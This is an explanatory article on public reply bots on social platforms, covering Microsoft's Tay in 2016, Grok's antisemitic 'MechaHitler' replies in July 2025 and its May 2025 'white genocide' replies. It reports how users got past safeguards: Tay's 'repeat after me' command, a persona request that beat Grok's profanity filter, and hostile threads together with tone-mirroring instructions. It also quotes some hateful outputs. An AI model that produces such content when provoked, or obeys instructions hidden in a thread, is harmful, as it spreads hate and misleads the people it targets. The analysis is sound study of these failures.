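# Public reply bots on social platforms and provoked chatbot misbehavior

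## What is a public reply bot, and how does it differ from a private chat assistant?

A public reply bot is a chatbot that answers users in a public feed, from an account that belongs to its operator. The best-known one in 2026 is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It answers people on X (formerly Twitter) as @grok. Anyone following the conversation can read, copy, quote or argue with the answer. A private assistant shows its answers only to the person who asked, unless that person shares them. ChatGPT works this way, and so does most of the AI that social platforms have built into their apps.

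Today's public reply bots and private chat assistants both run on large language models, programs that have learned from a great deal of text to continue a passage piece by piece. The same product can be both. *Grok in the Wild* (2026), a study by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues of three months of Grok's activity, describes how Grok replies with a public post when a user on X tags @grok, but explains a post in a chat window when the user clicks the button at the post's top right.

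In the definition, the operator's account matters as much as the feed. Social networks have long had bots, and many post from accounts that pass for ordinary people, which hides who runs them. Mei and colleagues mention one malicious network on X that appeared to use ChatGPT to write its posts. A public reply bot carries its maker's name, so people know whom to ask when it posts something vile.

### The path of one reply

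*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of more than a million posts from threads involving Grok. In one thread, a user posted a condolence message after deadly rains in Nepal, with an offer of help from India. A second user tagged Grok in a reply and asked it to translate the message into English with curse words added, in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg. Grok posted the translation as requested in the same thread.

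A user invokes a public reply bot, or calls it into a conversation, by tagging it. Grok has answered tags since March 2025. Heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* explained at the time that a user could continue the exchange by replying without a new tag, although a follow-up request in Heise's own test got no answer. The user's account must also be public. According to Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026), @grok is an ordinary X account that does not follow other users, so it cannot see or reply to posts from protected accounts, which only approved followers can read.

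Next the system gathers the thread context, the earlier posts that the bot receives along with the request. In the Nepal case, the key context is the condolence message. Most invocations depend on earlier posts. In the 41,735 interactions that Mei and colleagues sampled between August and November 2025, about half of the tags came deep in a thread, another 37% came directly beneath its opening post, and only about 6% opened a thread. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports a higher share of thread-openers, 20% of 169,137 requests from Grok's first three months on X. The gap may reflect a change in habits or different sampling methods, but in both samples at least four in five requests were replies to existing posts. Some users type only the tag, leaving the thread as the entire request.

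The model receives the thread together with its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that come before every request. Private assistants have system prompts as well. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects system prompts on a weblog, reproduces a passage from the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The passage contains facts about events after the model's training data ends and instructions to describe them fairly, without personal opinions. xAI publishes prompts for both "our Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot on X", which it describes as two products.

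An operator writing instructions for a public bot also has to decide how it should behave in a group conversation. In July 2025, @grok's instructions included the line "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and another line told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the @grok account blamed these lines, among others, for replies that took cues from hateful posts earlier in a thread, in the week when Grok praised Hitler. Willison pointed out that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the history of the published prompts, so outsiders reading those prompts could not have found every line.

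The system may also use retrieval, which means looking things up when a question is asked and adding the results to the text the model reads. Grok can search public X posts and the web in real time, and X lets Grok decide whether a question needs a search. A post that a stranger wrote a minute ago can therefore shape the answer. The model may then be working from the operator's instructions and three kinds of text the operator did not write: the user's request, other people's posts in the thread and the search results.

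The model generates a reply from this material. The Snoop Dogg request is a persona request, which asks the bot to answer in a character's voice or a set style. Migliarini and colleagues think the model put the style instruction above its profanity filter. At this stage, an operator can add a pre-posting filter, which checks the finished reply and can block it.

The bot's reply appears under the operator's name, beneath the post that asked for it. Grok answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it in autumn 2025. But it received more than 7.1 million requests in the last week of August alone, so no staff of editors could have read its replies before they were posted.

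### Public bots and private assistants compared

| | Public reply bot | Private assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the answer? | Anyone who can see the thread | The person who asked, unless that person shares it |
| Whose name is on it? | The operator's, as the author of a public post | The product's, in a window that only the user sees |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, request and thread included, until somebody deletes them | Rarely; they have a screenshot, or whatever the company releases |
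| Can it land in front of the person it is about? | Yes, even directly beneath that person's own post | Only if somebody passes it on |
| Who supplies the context? | The operator, the user, other people in the thread, and live search | The operator and the user, plus any search |

The row on checking needs qualification because the public record is less complete than it looks. When Mei and colleagues went back for Grok's replies 48 hours after first collecting them, they could retrieve only 85%. They manually checked some of the missing replies and found that in most cases the user's request was gone too. A user who deletes a provocation can apparently remove the bot's reply as well. Migliarini and colleagues add that X's moderators may have removed the worst replies before anyone could collect them, so they treat their count of toxic replies as a lower bound.

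Private chats are even harder to study. Researchers depend on what companies report from their own logs, or on collections such as WildChat, which gathered more than a million conversations through public chatbot services. Migliarini and colleagues compare their dataset of Grok threads with WildChat and two others. The private conversations all have one user and one assistant, and those in WildChat average about two and a half turns. The Grok threads have several human participants and average six turns. The difference in length is exaggerated a little because the team excluded Grok threads with fewer than two turns, but the difference in who takes part is real.

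Someone who wants a private chat assistant to misbehave has to write or paste in all the provocative text. In a public thread, other people may already have written it, in which case the user only has to find a nasty enough conversation and tag the bot.

### Which bots fit the definition today

Grok on X is a clear example of a public reply bot. By early August 2025, xAI was letting all X users tag it, with tighter limits for those who do not pay.

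AskPerplexity, an X account belonging to the AI search company Perplexity, was also a public reply bot, at least in 2025. Bobek and colleagues had to remove its replies from their data to study Grok alone. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports an estimate by the researchers Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand that users sent almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between March and September 2025. The estimate combines the two bots and doesn't show whether AskPerplexity was still replying in late 2026.

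In May 2026 Meta began testing a newer reply bot, @meta.ai, on Threads, its rival to X, for users in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Users can ask it a question in their own post or tag it under someone else's, and it replies publicly. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* called the feature Grok-like and raised the possibility that users would manipulate it as they had manipulated Grok. Users can mute the account and hide its replies under their own posts, but they cannot block it, The Next Web (2026) reported in late July, when the public test still covered only those five countries. Muting hides the bot only from the person who mutes it, so everyone else can still see its posts, including any about that person.

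An older example, Microsoft's Tay, answered strangers on Twitter in 2016 and has long been offline.

Most assistants on social platforms talk with users privately, as Bobek and colleagues note, citing Meta AI on Instagram as an example. Meta has promoted private chat much more than public replies. In the same week of July, it opened one-to-one messages with Meta AI to all Threads users worldwide, as Fielding (2026) noted in *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*. It already offered them on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to The Next Web, the company said it was responding to users who wanted the bot's context without sharing their conversations publicly.

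Meta is also testing "side chats" on WhatsApp, in which a member of a group chat asks Meta AI about the conversation and only that member sees the answer. The bot can draw on the group's conversation, as a public reply bot draws on a thread, but it answers one person, as a private assistant does. A user might still provoke it into an offensive reply, but the rest of the group would not see it.

"Grok Bots", which xAI launched in August 2026, are easy to confuse with @grok because of their name. They are agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. *X launches Grok Bot rewards program to showcase AI utility* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes xAI's description of them as having their own computers, signing in to the tools their users already work with, and coming back only when something needs approval. X pays selected users for sharing useful templates for these agents, so posts about Grok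 Bots do appear in the feed. But a Grok Bot works for one person, whereas @grok answers anyone who tags it and does so under its own name. If a Grok Bot posted on X from its user's account, the post would carry the user's name, so the bot would fall outside the definition.

### The claim about publicness

A provocation is a prompt written to make a bot say something offensive, false, absurd or embarrassing. People also provoke private assistants, sometimes successfully. Critics of public bots argue that replying in public amplifies provoked misbehavior, meaning that a reply reaches more people, is imitated more or has greater consequences because it was public. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

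Public reply bots may attract more provocation than private chat assistants. Migliarini and colleagues argue that people on social platforms manage an identity in front of an audience, which gives them incentives that are absent from private chats, such as winning an argument for show. But a public request carries the provoker's name, so some people who would try anything in a private chat may hold back in front of their followers or employer.

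Another difference is that a bad reply spreads wider and faster when it first appears in a feed. A private answer has one reader by default, but that reader can post a screenshot to the same feed, and many public replies go unnoticed, so the size of the difference is an open question.

The remaining claim is that public misbehavior has heavier consequences than misbehavior in a private chat, both for the operator, whose name is on the post, and for anyone the post insults or lies about. But being public could also limit the harm, because bystanders can see and correct the reply, and the operator can be pressed to take it down.

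All three claims are hard to test because public failures are easy to find and count, while private ones mostly stay in company logs. Even if both kinds of bot misbehaved equally often, more of the public bots' failures would be known.

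## What happened when Microsoft's Tay answered strangers on Twitter?

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it offline about 16 hours later. In that time it posted more than 96,000 tweets, including Holocaust denial, praise of Hitler and calls for genocide. Users provoked many of these on purpose, but people who studied the tweets disagree about whether users taught Tay to be abusive or simply dictated the abuse to it.

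### Sixteen hours

Microsoft's Technology and Research and Bing teams built Tay to study "conversational understanding", according to the project's website, which Snopes quoted. They aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the slang of a teenage girl. Its language came from anonymized public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that people could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The Irish news site The Journal noted that Twitter had verified the account. *The Tay Experiment* (Law, 2016) reproduced the profile, which began "The official account of Tay, Microsoft's A.I. fam" and ended "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets."

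The fullest timeline of the day comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Thomas worked from Tay's replies and from threads on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users like to provoke people they see as mainstream. The first thread about Tay opened at 11:00. For nearly six hours the board's users provoked the bot more or less at random. They found the answers funny, but Thomas saw no sign that the bot was changing. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever the person wrote next. By 16:55 another user had posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/.

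According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, more people joined in, some from the forum 8chan, once they saw that Tay would post almost anything. They also found a game in which Tay circled a face in a photo and put a message over it, and they sent in a picture of Hitler. Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute over its whole run, far too many for its staff to read before they were posted.

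Microsoft had expected some trouble. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* noted that Tay had prepared replies on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that the bot also had some filters for vulgarity. During the day, its answers about Gamergate, a campaign of online harassment against women in gaming, went from mild support to near-identical condemnations. The Washington Post took the change as a sign that staff had begun to intervene. Thomas counted the condemnations among several hand-written rules that overrode the bot's normal replies.

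Shortly after midnight Tay tweeted that it needed sleep, then went offline. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, one of which disappeared while The Washington Post was writing about it. Many others were still up when Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016) came out.

Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. On March 24, the company called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram 2016). Another statement, carried by DW, blamed a coordinated effort by some users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On March 25, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologized on the company blog in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse but "had made a critical oversight for this specific attack",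 and that Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility. The BBC's *Tay* noted that Lee did not say what the oversight was. TNW's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) credited the company with accepting responsibility instead of simply blaming users, although Lee's post also put some blame on users by describing a coordinated attack.

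Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, the company switched it on by accident during testing. Tay got stuck in a loop and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, Fortune (2016) reported. Microsoft then stopped it and made the account private. Tay's successor, Zo, arrived that December and ran until 2019. Zo refused to discuss politics or religion, and if a user kept pressing, it left the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye".

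### Did Tay learn the abuse or repeat it?

Microsoft's own statements support the view that Tay learned its offensive replies from users. The company had advertised a bot that got smarter by talking, and its first statement tied the replies to what the bot was learning. MIT Technology Review wrote that Tay had trained on nasty tweets and produced what seemed like proper rejoinders. BuzzFeed News reported that trolls used the repeat game to feed Tay hate speech, which Tay absorbed and then began to produce unprompted. According to a copy on PromptRiskDB, the security catalogue ATLAS, which lists known attacks on AI systems, similarly describes users skewing Tay's data toward racist language with the repeat function. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, still gave this explanation in a 2019 book, *Tools and Weapons*. In GeekWire's summary, Twitter "pranksters" trained the bot to be racist in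 little more than a day.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security blogger, argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that Tay's offensive tweets had nothing to do with learning. After going through tens of thousands of Tay's tweets, he concluded that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated by users. A user told Tay to repeat, Tay agreed, the user typed something vile and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only Tay's post. Ottenheimer compared this to recording your own voice, playing it back and announcing that the tape recorder is alive. He published only a small sample, which he described as non-random, so readers can't verify how often this happened. But The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), despite its headline, also reported that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed.

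An exchange in a BuzzFeed News report is better explained by Tay repeating users' words than by Tay learning from them. A user tried to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark, and Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then turned to the repeat game. Whatever limited Tay's ordinary replies apparently did not apply to text that a user supplied.

In the first version of the timeline, Thomas claimed that phrases dictated to Tay entered its language system, where the bot could reuse and remix them. Thomas then looked for examples of reuse, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update.

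The origin of Tay's "repeat after me" command is less certain. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas, who had no access to Tay's code, inferred that it came from ALICE, free chatbot software that runs on hand-written rules pairing what a user types with a fixed response. One rule made the bot echo whatever followed the words "repeat this". The match is loose, though, because the ALICE bot Thomas tried answered "repeat after me" with only a row of dots, and the written rule for that phrase was a refusal to play word games.

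Reporters also found offensive answers that nobody seemed to have dictated. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust happened, it answered "It was made up", according to IBTimes UK. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also posted "i love feminism now". Thomas warned that many of the images in the press came from social media, where trolls could have cropped out the dictation command. But Thomas found the original Gervais thread in Google's cache, with no command before the reply.

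So Tay could offend without being told what to say, but that doesn't show it learned to do so from the people tweeting at it that day. Microsoft had built it from public data, which could easily have contained ugly associations before launch. Thomas read the Gervais sentence as an ordinary mistake by a program assembling phrases from a large body of text. The contradictory answers about feminism also look more like a bot drawing on many people's old remarks than one that users were steadily pushing one way. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) concluded that trolls exploited the command and that Tay also internalized some of their language, but its example of Tay internalizing language is the Gervais reply again.

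A third possibility, between the other two, is that Tay repeated some users' abuse to others without being retrained. Tay was the American version of XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft had launched in China. Zhou, Li and colleagues, the engineers behind XiaoIce, explain in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) that it finds many of its replies by searching a store of past conversations. By 2018, 70% of its responses came from its own earlier chats. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at an early stage, called it a search engine and said it had nothing to do with AI. If Tay worked this way and stored conversations within hours, some of the abuse could have reappeared in later replies. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether it did either.

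Microsoft's logs could settle most of this. Someone could search them to see whether phrases that users dictated appeared in later replies to people who hadn't asked for them. The logs would also show how many of the offensive tweets followed a command, whether the model changed at all during the 16 hours, and who wrote the Gamergate answers. Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020) notes that the public doesn't know whether Microsoft built in the ability to repeat phrases or the bot learned it. The tweets alone would partly show whether dictated phrases reappeared, but Microsoft deleted many of them and closed the account. A writer in Prospect thought the 96,000 tweets could be invaluable data for social psychology and wanted Microsoft to put Tay back online.

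The evidence so far suggests that users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets. No one has shown that Tay learned abusive language from users during its day online, but no one has ruled it out.

### A stranger's words under Microsoft's name

Chatbots had been repeating users' words back to them for years before Tay. In a private chat this is close to harmless, since only the user sees a repeated slur unless they share a screenshot.

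When Tay repeated a user's words on command, they appeared on Twitter as a new post from a verified account that Microsoft called official. Anyone could open the post and confirm that it came from Tay, and a journalist could quote it as Microsoft's bot calling for genocide. The command was in the user's own tweet, which a screenshot could leave out. Ottenheimer noted that most users didn't delete their commands, so anyone who opened the thread could see the trick. But people who saw only a screenshot of Tay's tweet saw Microsoft's name and not the name of the person who had written the sentence.

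The person prompting Tay could also choose a target. The game developer Zoe Quinn, whom Gamergate's supporters had harassed for years, posted a screenshot of Tay insulting Quinn at another user's prompting. In tweets that Business Insider collected, Quinn asked whether Pepsi hadn't just "got tricked" into tweeting out *Mein Kampf*. The brand was probably Coca-Cola, which ran an automated Twitter campaign in 2015. The comparison is apt for either brand, because Tay's repeat command also posted what the public sent it, and an account that does this automatically can disgrace its owner even if it doesn't learn from users.

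### Why XiaoIce had no such day

Microsoft had some reason to expect better, since its chatbot XiaoIce had been running in China since May 2014. Lee wrote in the apology that some 40 million people were using it. XiaoIce's success had made the team wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment". BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and had never seen anything like Tay's first day.

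XiaoIce also operated outside private chat. On the day Tay launched, Fortune (2016) reported that XiaoIce had been conversing with 15 million people through Weibo, China's closest equivalent to Twitter. But that figure doesn't separate public replies from private messages, and XiaoIce also ran on the messaging apps WeChat and QQ. Much of its use sounds private. Users typically spent 15 to 20 minutes at a time talking about "their day, problems, hopes, and dreams", according to a passage of Smith's book that Gizmodo quoted. An article from Santa Clara University cites a New York Times report that people turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job.

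The engineers had designed XiaoIce for that use. For the WeChat version, Zhou and colleagues collected conversations from millions of people and labeled each person as a "desired" user or not, depending partly on whether the conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so the team gave XiaoIce the persona of a reliable, affectionate 18-year-old girl. They judged it by how long people kept talking to it over months, which gave them little reason to reward a shocking one-off reply. They also removed inappropriate content from the stored conversations it drew on, though this may not have been much of a difference from Tay, since Microsoft said it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" Tay's data as well.

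Some differences between Tay and XiaoIce had nothing to do with design. XiaoIce had been in live use for almost two years when Tay appeared, and it may never have met an organized campaign like the one on /pol/. Chinese platforms remove politically sensitive posts under state censorship, so some provocations and bad replies could have disappeared before foreign reporters noticed them. If XiaoIce had no repeat command, that alone could explain much of the contrast. The BBC attributed the contrast to Western audiences, who treated a bot they could influence much as children treat a Furby they can teach to swear. In a passage that Gadgets 360 quoted, Smith drew a lesson about cultural norms and the need for stronger safeguards. Comparing only two bots with this many differences can't show how much any one difference mattered.

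Tay was also available to Americans on Kik and GroupMe that day, but the offensive posts that The Verge, The Washington Post and Business Insider collected were tweets. Perhaps few people tried to provoke it where so few others would see the result, or perhaps they did and the replies stayed private. Microsoft's records of those chats would show which explanation is right.

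## Why did Grok praise Hitler on X in July 2025?

On July 8, 2025, Grok's public account on X praised Hitler, mocked people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed old instructions that were accidentally restored and made Grok match the tone of the posts around it. Musk said that Grok was too compliant and users had manipulated it. Each explanation accounts for many of that day's replies, but some replies fit neither. Grok had also begun posting about supposed Jewish control of Hollywood two days earlier, before the old instructions returned.

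### The changes before July 8

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok sounded like the mainstream press. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" when it answered that right-wing political violence since 2016 had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence. In June, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the answers included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

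On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the weekend the company added two instructions to the published system prompt, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Users soon complained of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). When The New York Times asked its question about political violence again, Grok now answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

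The Hollywood replies came that Sunday. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced one thread in *No Grok No*, a post about the episode. The thread began with a viral claim that enjoying movies becomes almost impossible "once you know". A user asked Grok, "once I know what?", and Grok cited propaganda and forced diversity. Someone else asked if this was true, and Grok said yes. Then a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and injected these themes, and Grok named Jewish executives. On July 7, Grok was still defending its Hollywood answers in a post that MobileSyrup reproduced. A month earlier, according to eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic.

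### July 8

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed some code that the @grok account relied on. The next morning, a user posted a screenshot of a TikTok video in which a woman reacted to a sexist comment about women in the military. Another user tagged Grok and asked, "Who is this lady?" According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*, Grok replied that she was Cindy Steinberg, a radical leftist celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. It then commented on the surname with "Every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase that people post next to Jewish names.

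The identification was wrong. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok as early as 2021, and the X account that Grok tagged seemed to have no connection to the woman. According to a New York Times article excerpted in the AI Incident Database, an account called Cindy Steinberg had called the dead children "future fascists", but the account was a fake made to stir up outrage. Users told Grok about the mistake, and CBS News reported that Grok acknowledged it several times but kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. Members of Congress from both parties later wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

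Far-right users noticed Grok's posts, and Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network known for extremist content, wrote "Incredible things are happening". A user replying to Torba asked Grok which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited "to deal with this problem". Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described camps. Elsewhere, neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories.

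MechaHitler is a character in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. Mowshowitz described the exchange behind Grok's use of the name as a trick, with "Gigajew" as the alternative, but considered it a weak one. Grok could have picked the other name, and the question didn't require it to add that it was "engineered for maximum based output". ("Based" is slang for being true to oneself, which the far right uses as praise for defying "woke" opinion.) Grok later called its use of the name "pure satire".

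At 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, xAI disabled @grok on X. Text replies stopped before image replies, according to NPR. About an hour later, the company posted from the bot's account that it was removing the inappropriate posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, which sounds like a filter. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the next day. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI apologized late on Friday, July 11, for "the horrific behavior that many experienced."

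### xAI's explanation

The web page *Groks instructies* carries xAI's full statement. xAI blamed an update to a "code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning code that runs before the model and helps prepare its input, and said the language model was not at fault. The update was live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first run.

The update added a set of deprecated instructions, which are instructions that xAI had retired but not removed from its code. They told Grok to:

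- mention any news, backstory or world event related to the post
- avoid stating the obvious
- be a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" that can joke when appropriate
- tell it like it is, without fear of offending politically correct people
- be extremely skeptical and not defer blindly to mainstream authority or media
- promise users no actions, such as making a post
- understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them
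- reply just like a human, keep it engaging and not repeat what the post already contains
- give no links or citations
- admit when it was guessing, and give reasons for the guess
- answer in the language of the post

xAI's staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8 and ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. They blamed three of the instructions: the one about offending people, the one about tone and the one about replying like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging. They also made it reinforce whatever users had already triggered in a thread, including hate speech. Instead of answering responsibly or refusing, it stuck to the earlier posts.

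xAI then deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system and tested it on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. It didn't publish the results of its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. It also didn't explain how the update got past its usual checks, which include testing @grok's prompt against the kinds of people who use X. One possibility is that those checks covered the intended prompt, and the extra text only came in later.

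### How a hostile thread becomes a hostile reply

Grok's reply continues from everything it has read, so the thread gives it a subject, vocabulary and mood before any instruction about tone takes effect. Normally the model's training keeps the reply close to an assistant's calm tone, no matter how angry the thread is.

An instruction to reflect the post's tone works against that training because it doesn't exclude contemptuous tones. "Reply to the post just like a human" has a similar effect, because the nearest examples of humans replying are the other posts in the thread. The bot was also told to be engaging without repeating the post. In a thread of jokes about Jews, a reply that keeps the tone and adds something new will probably be another joke about Jews, quite possibly a nastier one. xAI didn't describe this last effect, but it did list the instruction among the three it blamed.

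The exchange under Torba's post shows how much a thread can affect a bot's reply. The question about a historical figure didn't mention Jews. The posts above it gave "this problem" its meaning, and Grok accepted both that meaning and the premise. The Forward's *Calling itself 'MechaHitler,' Elon Musk's AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* reported that when a reporter asked Grok the same question the next morning, it named Nelson Mandela, with Martin Luther King Jr. and Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel as other contenders. By then xAI had changed the bot's instructions, so the missing thread may only partly explain the different answer.

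Once Grok has replied, its own post joins the thread and becomes context for the next request. Mowshowitz argued that this makes matters worse, because the model then predicts what someone who had written such posts would write next. This may be why Grok kept returning to Steinberg after acknowledging the mistake. One hostile post can also affect more than one reply. The sample that Bobek and colleagues collected had about 2.4 requests for every distinct post that users asked about.

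Grok can match a user's mood without adopting the user's claims. Migliarini and colleagues reproduce an exchange where a user complains that X lets a big account break rules it enforces on small ones. Grok answers "I get your frustration" and agrees that moderation is inconsistent, but rejects the idea of a conspiracy. Separating tone from claims is much harder when the posts are hateful, because it is difficult to write in a tone of contempt for Jews without saying something contemptuous about them.

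Tay mostly needed someone to dictate the offensive text. In July 2025, Grok wrote its own, and strangers' posts supplied much of the material.

The same instruction is less risky in a private chat, where the bot usually has only the user's tone to mirror. If someone politely asks who is in a photo, a bot that mirrors the person should answer politely. But an assistant that searches X can still bring strangers' posts into a private conversation.

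People who tried the private version of Grok that week reported that it behaved normally, according to Mowshowitz, and xAI said the problem affected none of its other services. These reports aren't a fair test of the instruction, because the faulty update applied only to @grok. A fair test would add the same lines to a private chat and ask the same questions with and without a hostile thread pasted in.

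### Which replies each explanation covers

Musk gave a shorter account than xAI. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to be manipulated". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reported that he later blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate the bot. This later explanation is close to xAI's but still emphasizes manipulation by users.

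| Reply | What came before it | Does following the thread explain it? | Does manipulation by users explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish executives and Hollywood, July 6 | A suggestive viral post, then leading questions | The thread may have helped, but the faulty update came later | Partly |
| "Every damn time" about Steinberg | "Who is this lady?" | Only if posts outside the thread count | No |
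| Hitler as the best person for "this problem" | A leading question under Torba's post | Yes | Yes |
| "MechaHitler" | A trick question about names | Partly | Yes |
| "88", a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler" | A request for a Holocaust joke in the same thread | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Steinberg's name in other conversations | Apparently nothing | Poorly | No |

The Steinberg reply is the hardest for Musk's explanation to cover, since the user asked an ordinary question. xAI's explanation fits better, though not because of anything hostile that Mediaite described in the thread. The old instructions told Grok to mention related news, which may be how the Texas floods got into an answer about a TikTok video. The fake account's post about the dead children, written to provoke people, was on X for Grok to find, and Grok reacted to it too. CBS News reported that several users noted Grok appeared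 to be pulling information from far-right troll accounts.

Some of the replies that looked unprovoked had been prompted. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* described Grok bringing up Steinberg unprompted, including in a post that invoked Hitler. The words it quoted match the reply under Torba's post, where Grok was answering a leading question. Mowshowitz also warned that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the bot read. Users could prompt Grok as often as they liked, and they shared the worst results. No one has published a count of how many replies that day were unprovoked.

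The biggest gap in xAI's account is the Hollywood replies, which came more than a day before the faulty update. The new instruction about politically incorrect claims is an obvious possible cause, though Mowshowitz doubted that it could have had such an effect alone. He cited an observer who had noticed a larger change that weekend, which removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. On July 9, before xAI disclosed the old instructions, he thought xAI had probably retrained the model as well. Private Grok's normal behavior is some evidence against retraining, unless the two products were using different versions of the model.

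xAI itself doesn't seem to have blamed the weekend instruction for long. It removed the line on July 8, but its revised prompt again told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, now with a demand for empirical evidence, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The Decoder called xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and traced the episode to Musk's efforts to build a political stance into the bot. Musk gave some support to this reading a few days later. Replying to a complaint that Grok was still too liberal, Musk said that attempts to move it away from that position tipped it into "mechahitler" too easily, as Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) recounted.

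Grok's own explanations are very weak evidence of why it praised Hitler. On July 8 it posted that Musk's tweaks had "dialed down the woke filters", and later that the Hitler replies came from an "earlier model iteration". A language model has no reliable access to the reasons for its output, and xAI's statement contradicts the claim about an earlier model.

### May 2025: an error that needed no provocation

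On May 14, two months earlier, Grok spent several hours answering all sorts of requests with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk has often promoted. These remarks had nothing to do with the threads they appeared in. A user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported salary was right got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Wired, as quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, reported that questions about HBO Max's name change and cuts to Medicaid got similar replies.

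More than a day later, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person. It also blamed an unauthorized modification for another reply that month, in which Grok said it was skeptical that the Nazis had killed six million Jews.

In May, Grok brought up the same subject in unrelated threads without anyone needing to manipulate it, which points to an instruction that it read every time. Its July replies varied much more with the conversation, as you would expect if it was drawing its material from the thread. Both incidents began with an operator error, but in July users could make its effects far worse by choosing where to tag the bot and what to ask.

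The May error was also easy to spot because the bot's replies were public. If a private assistant had changed the subject to South Africa, each user would have seen one strange answer and might have dismissed it. On X, users and reporters could compare the replies within hours.

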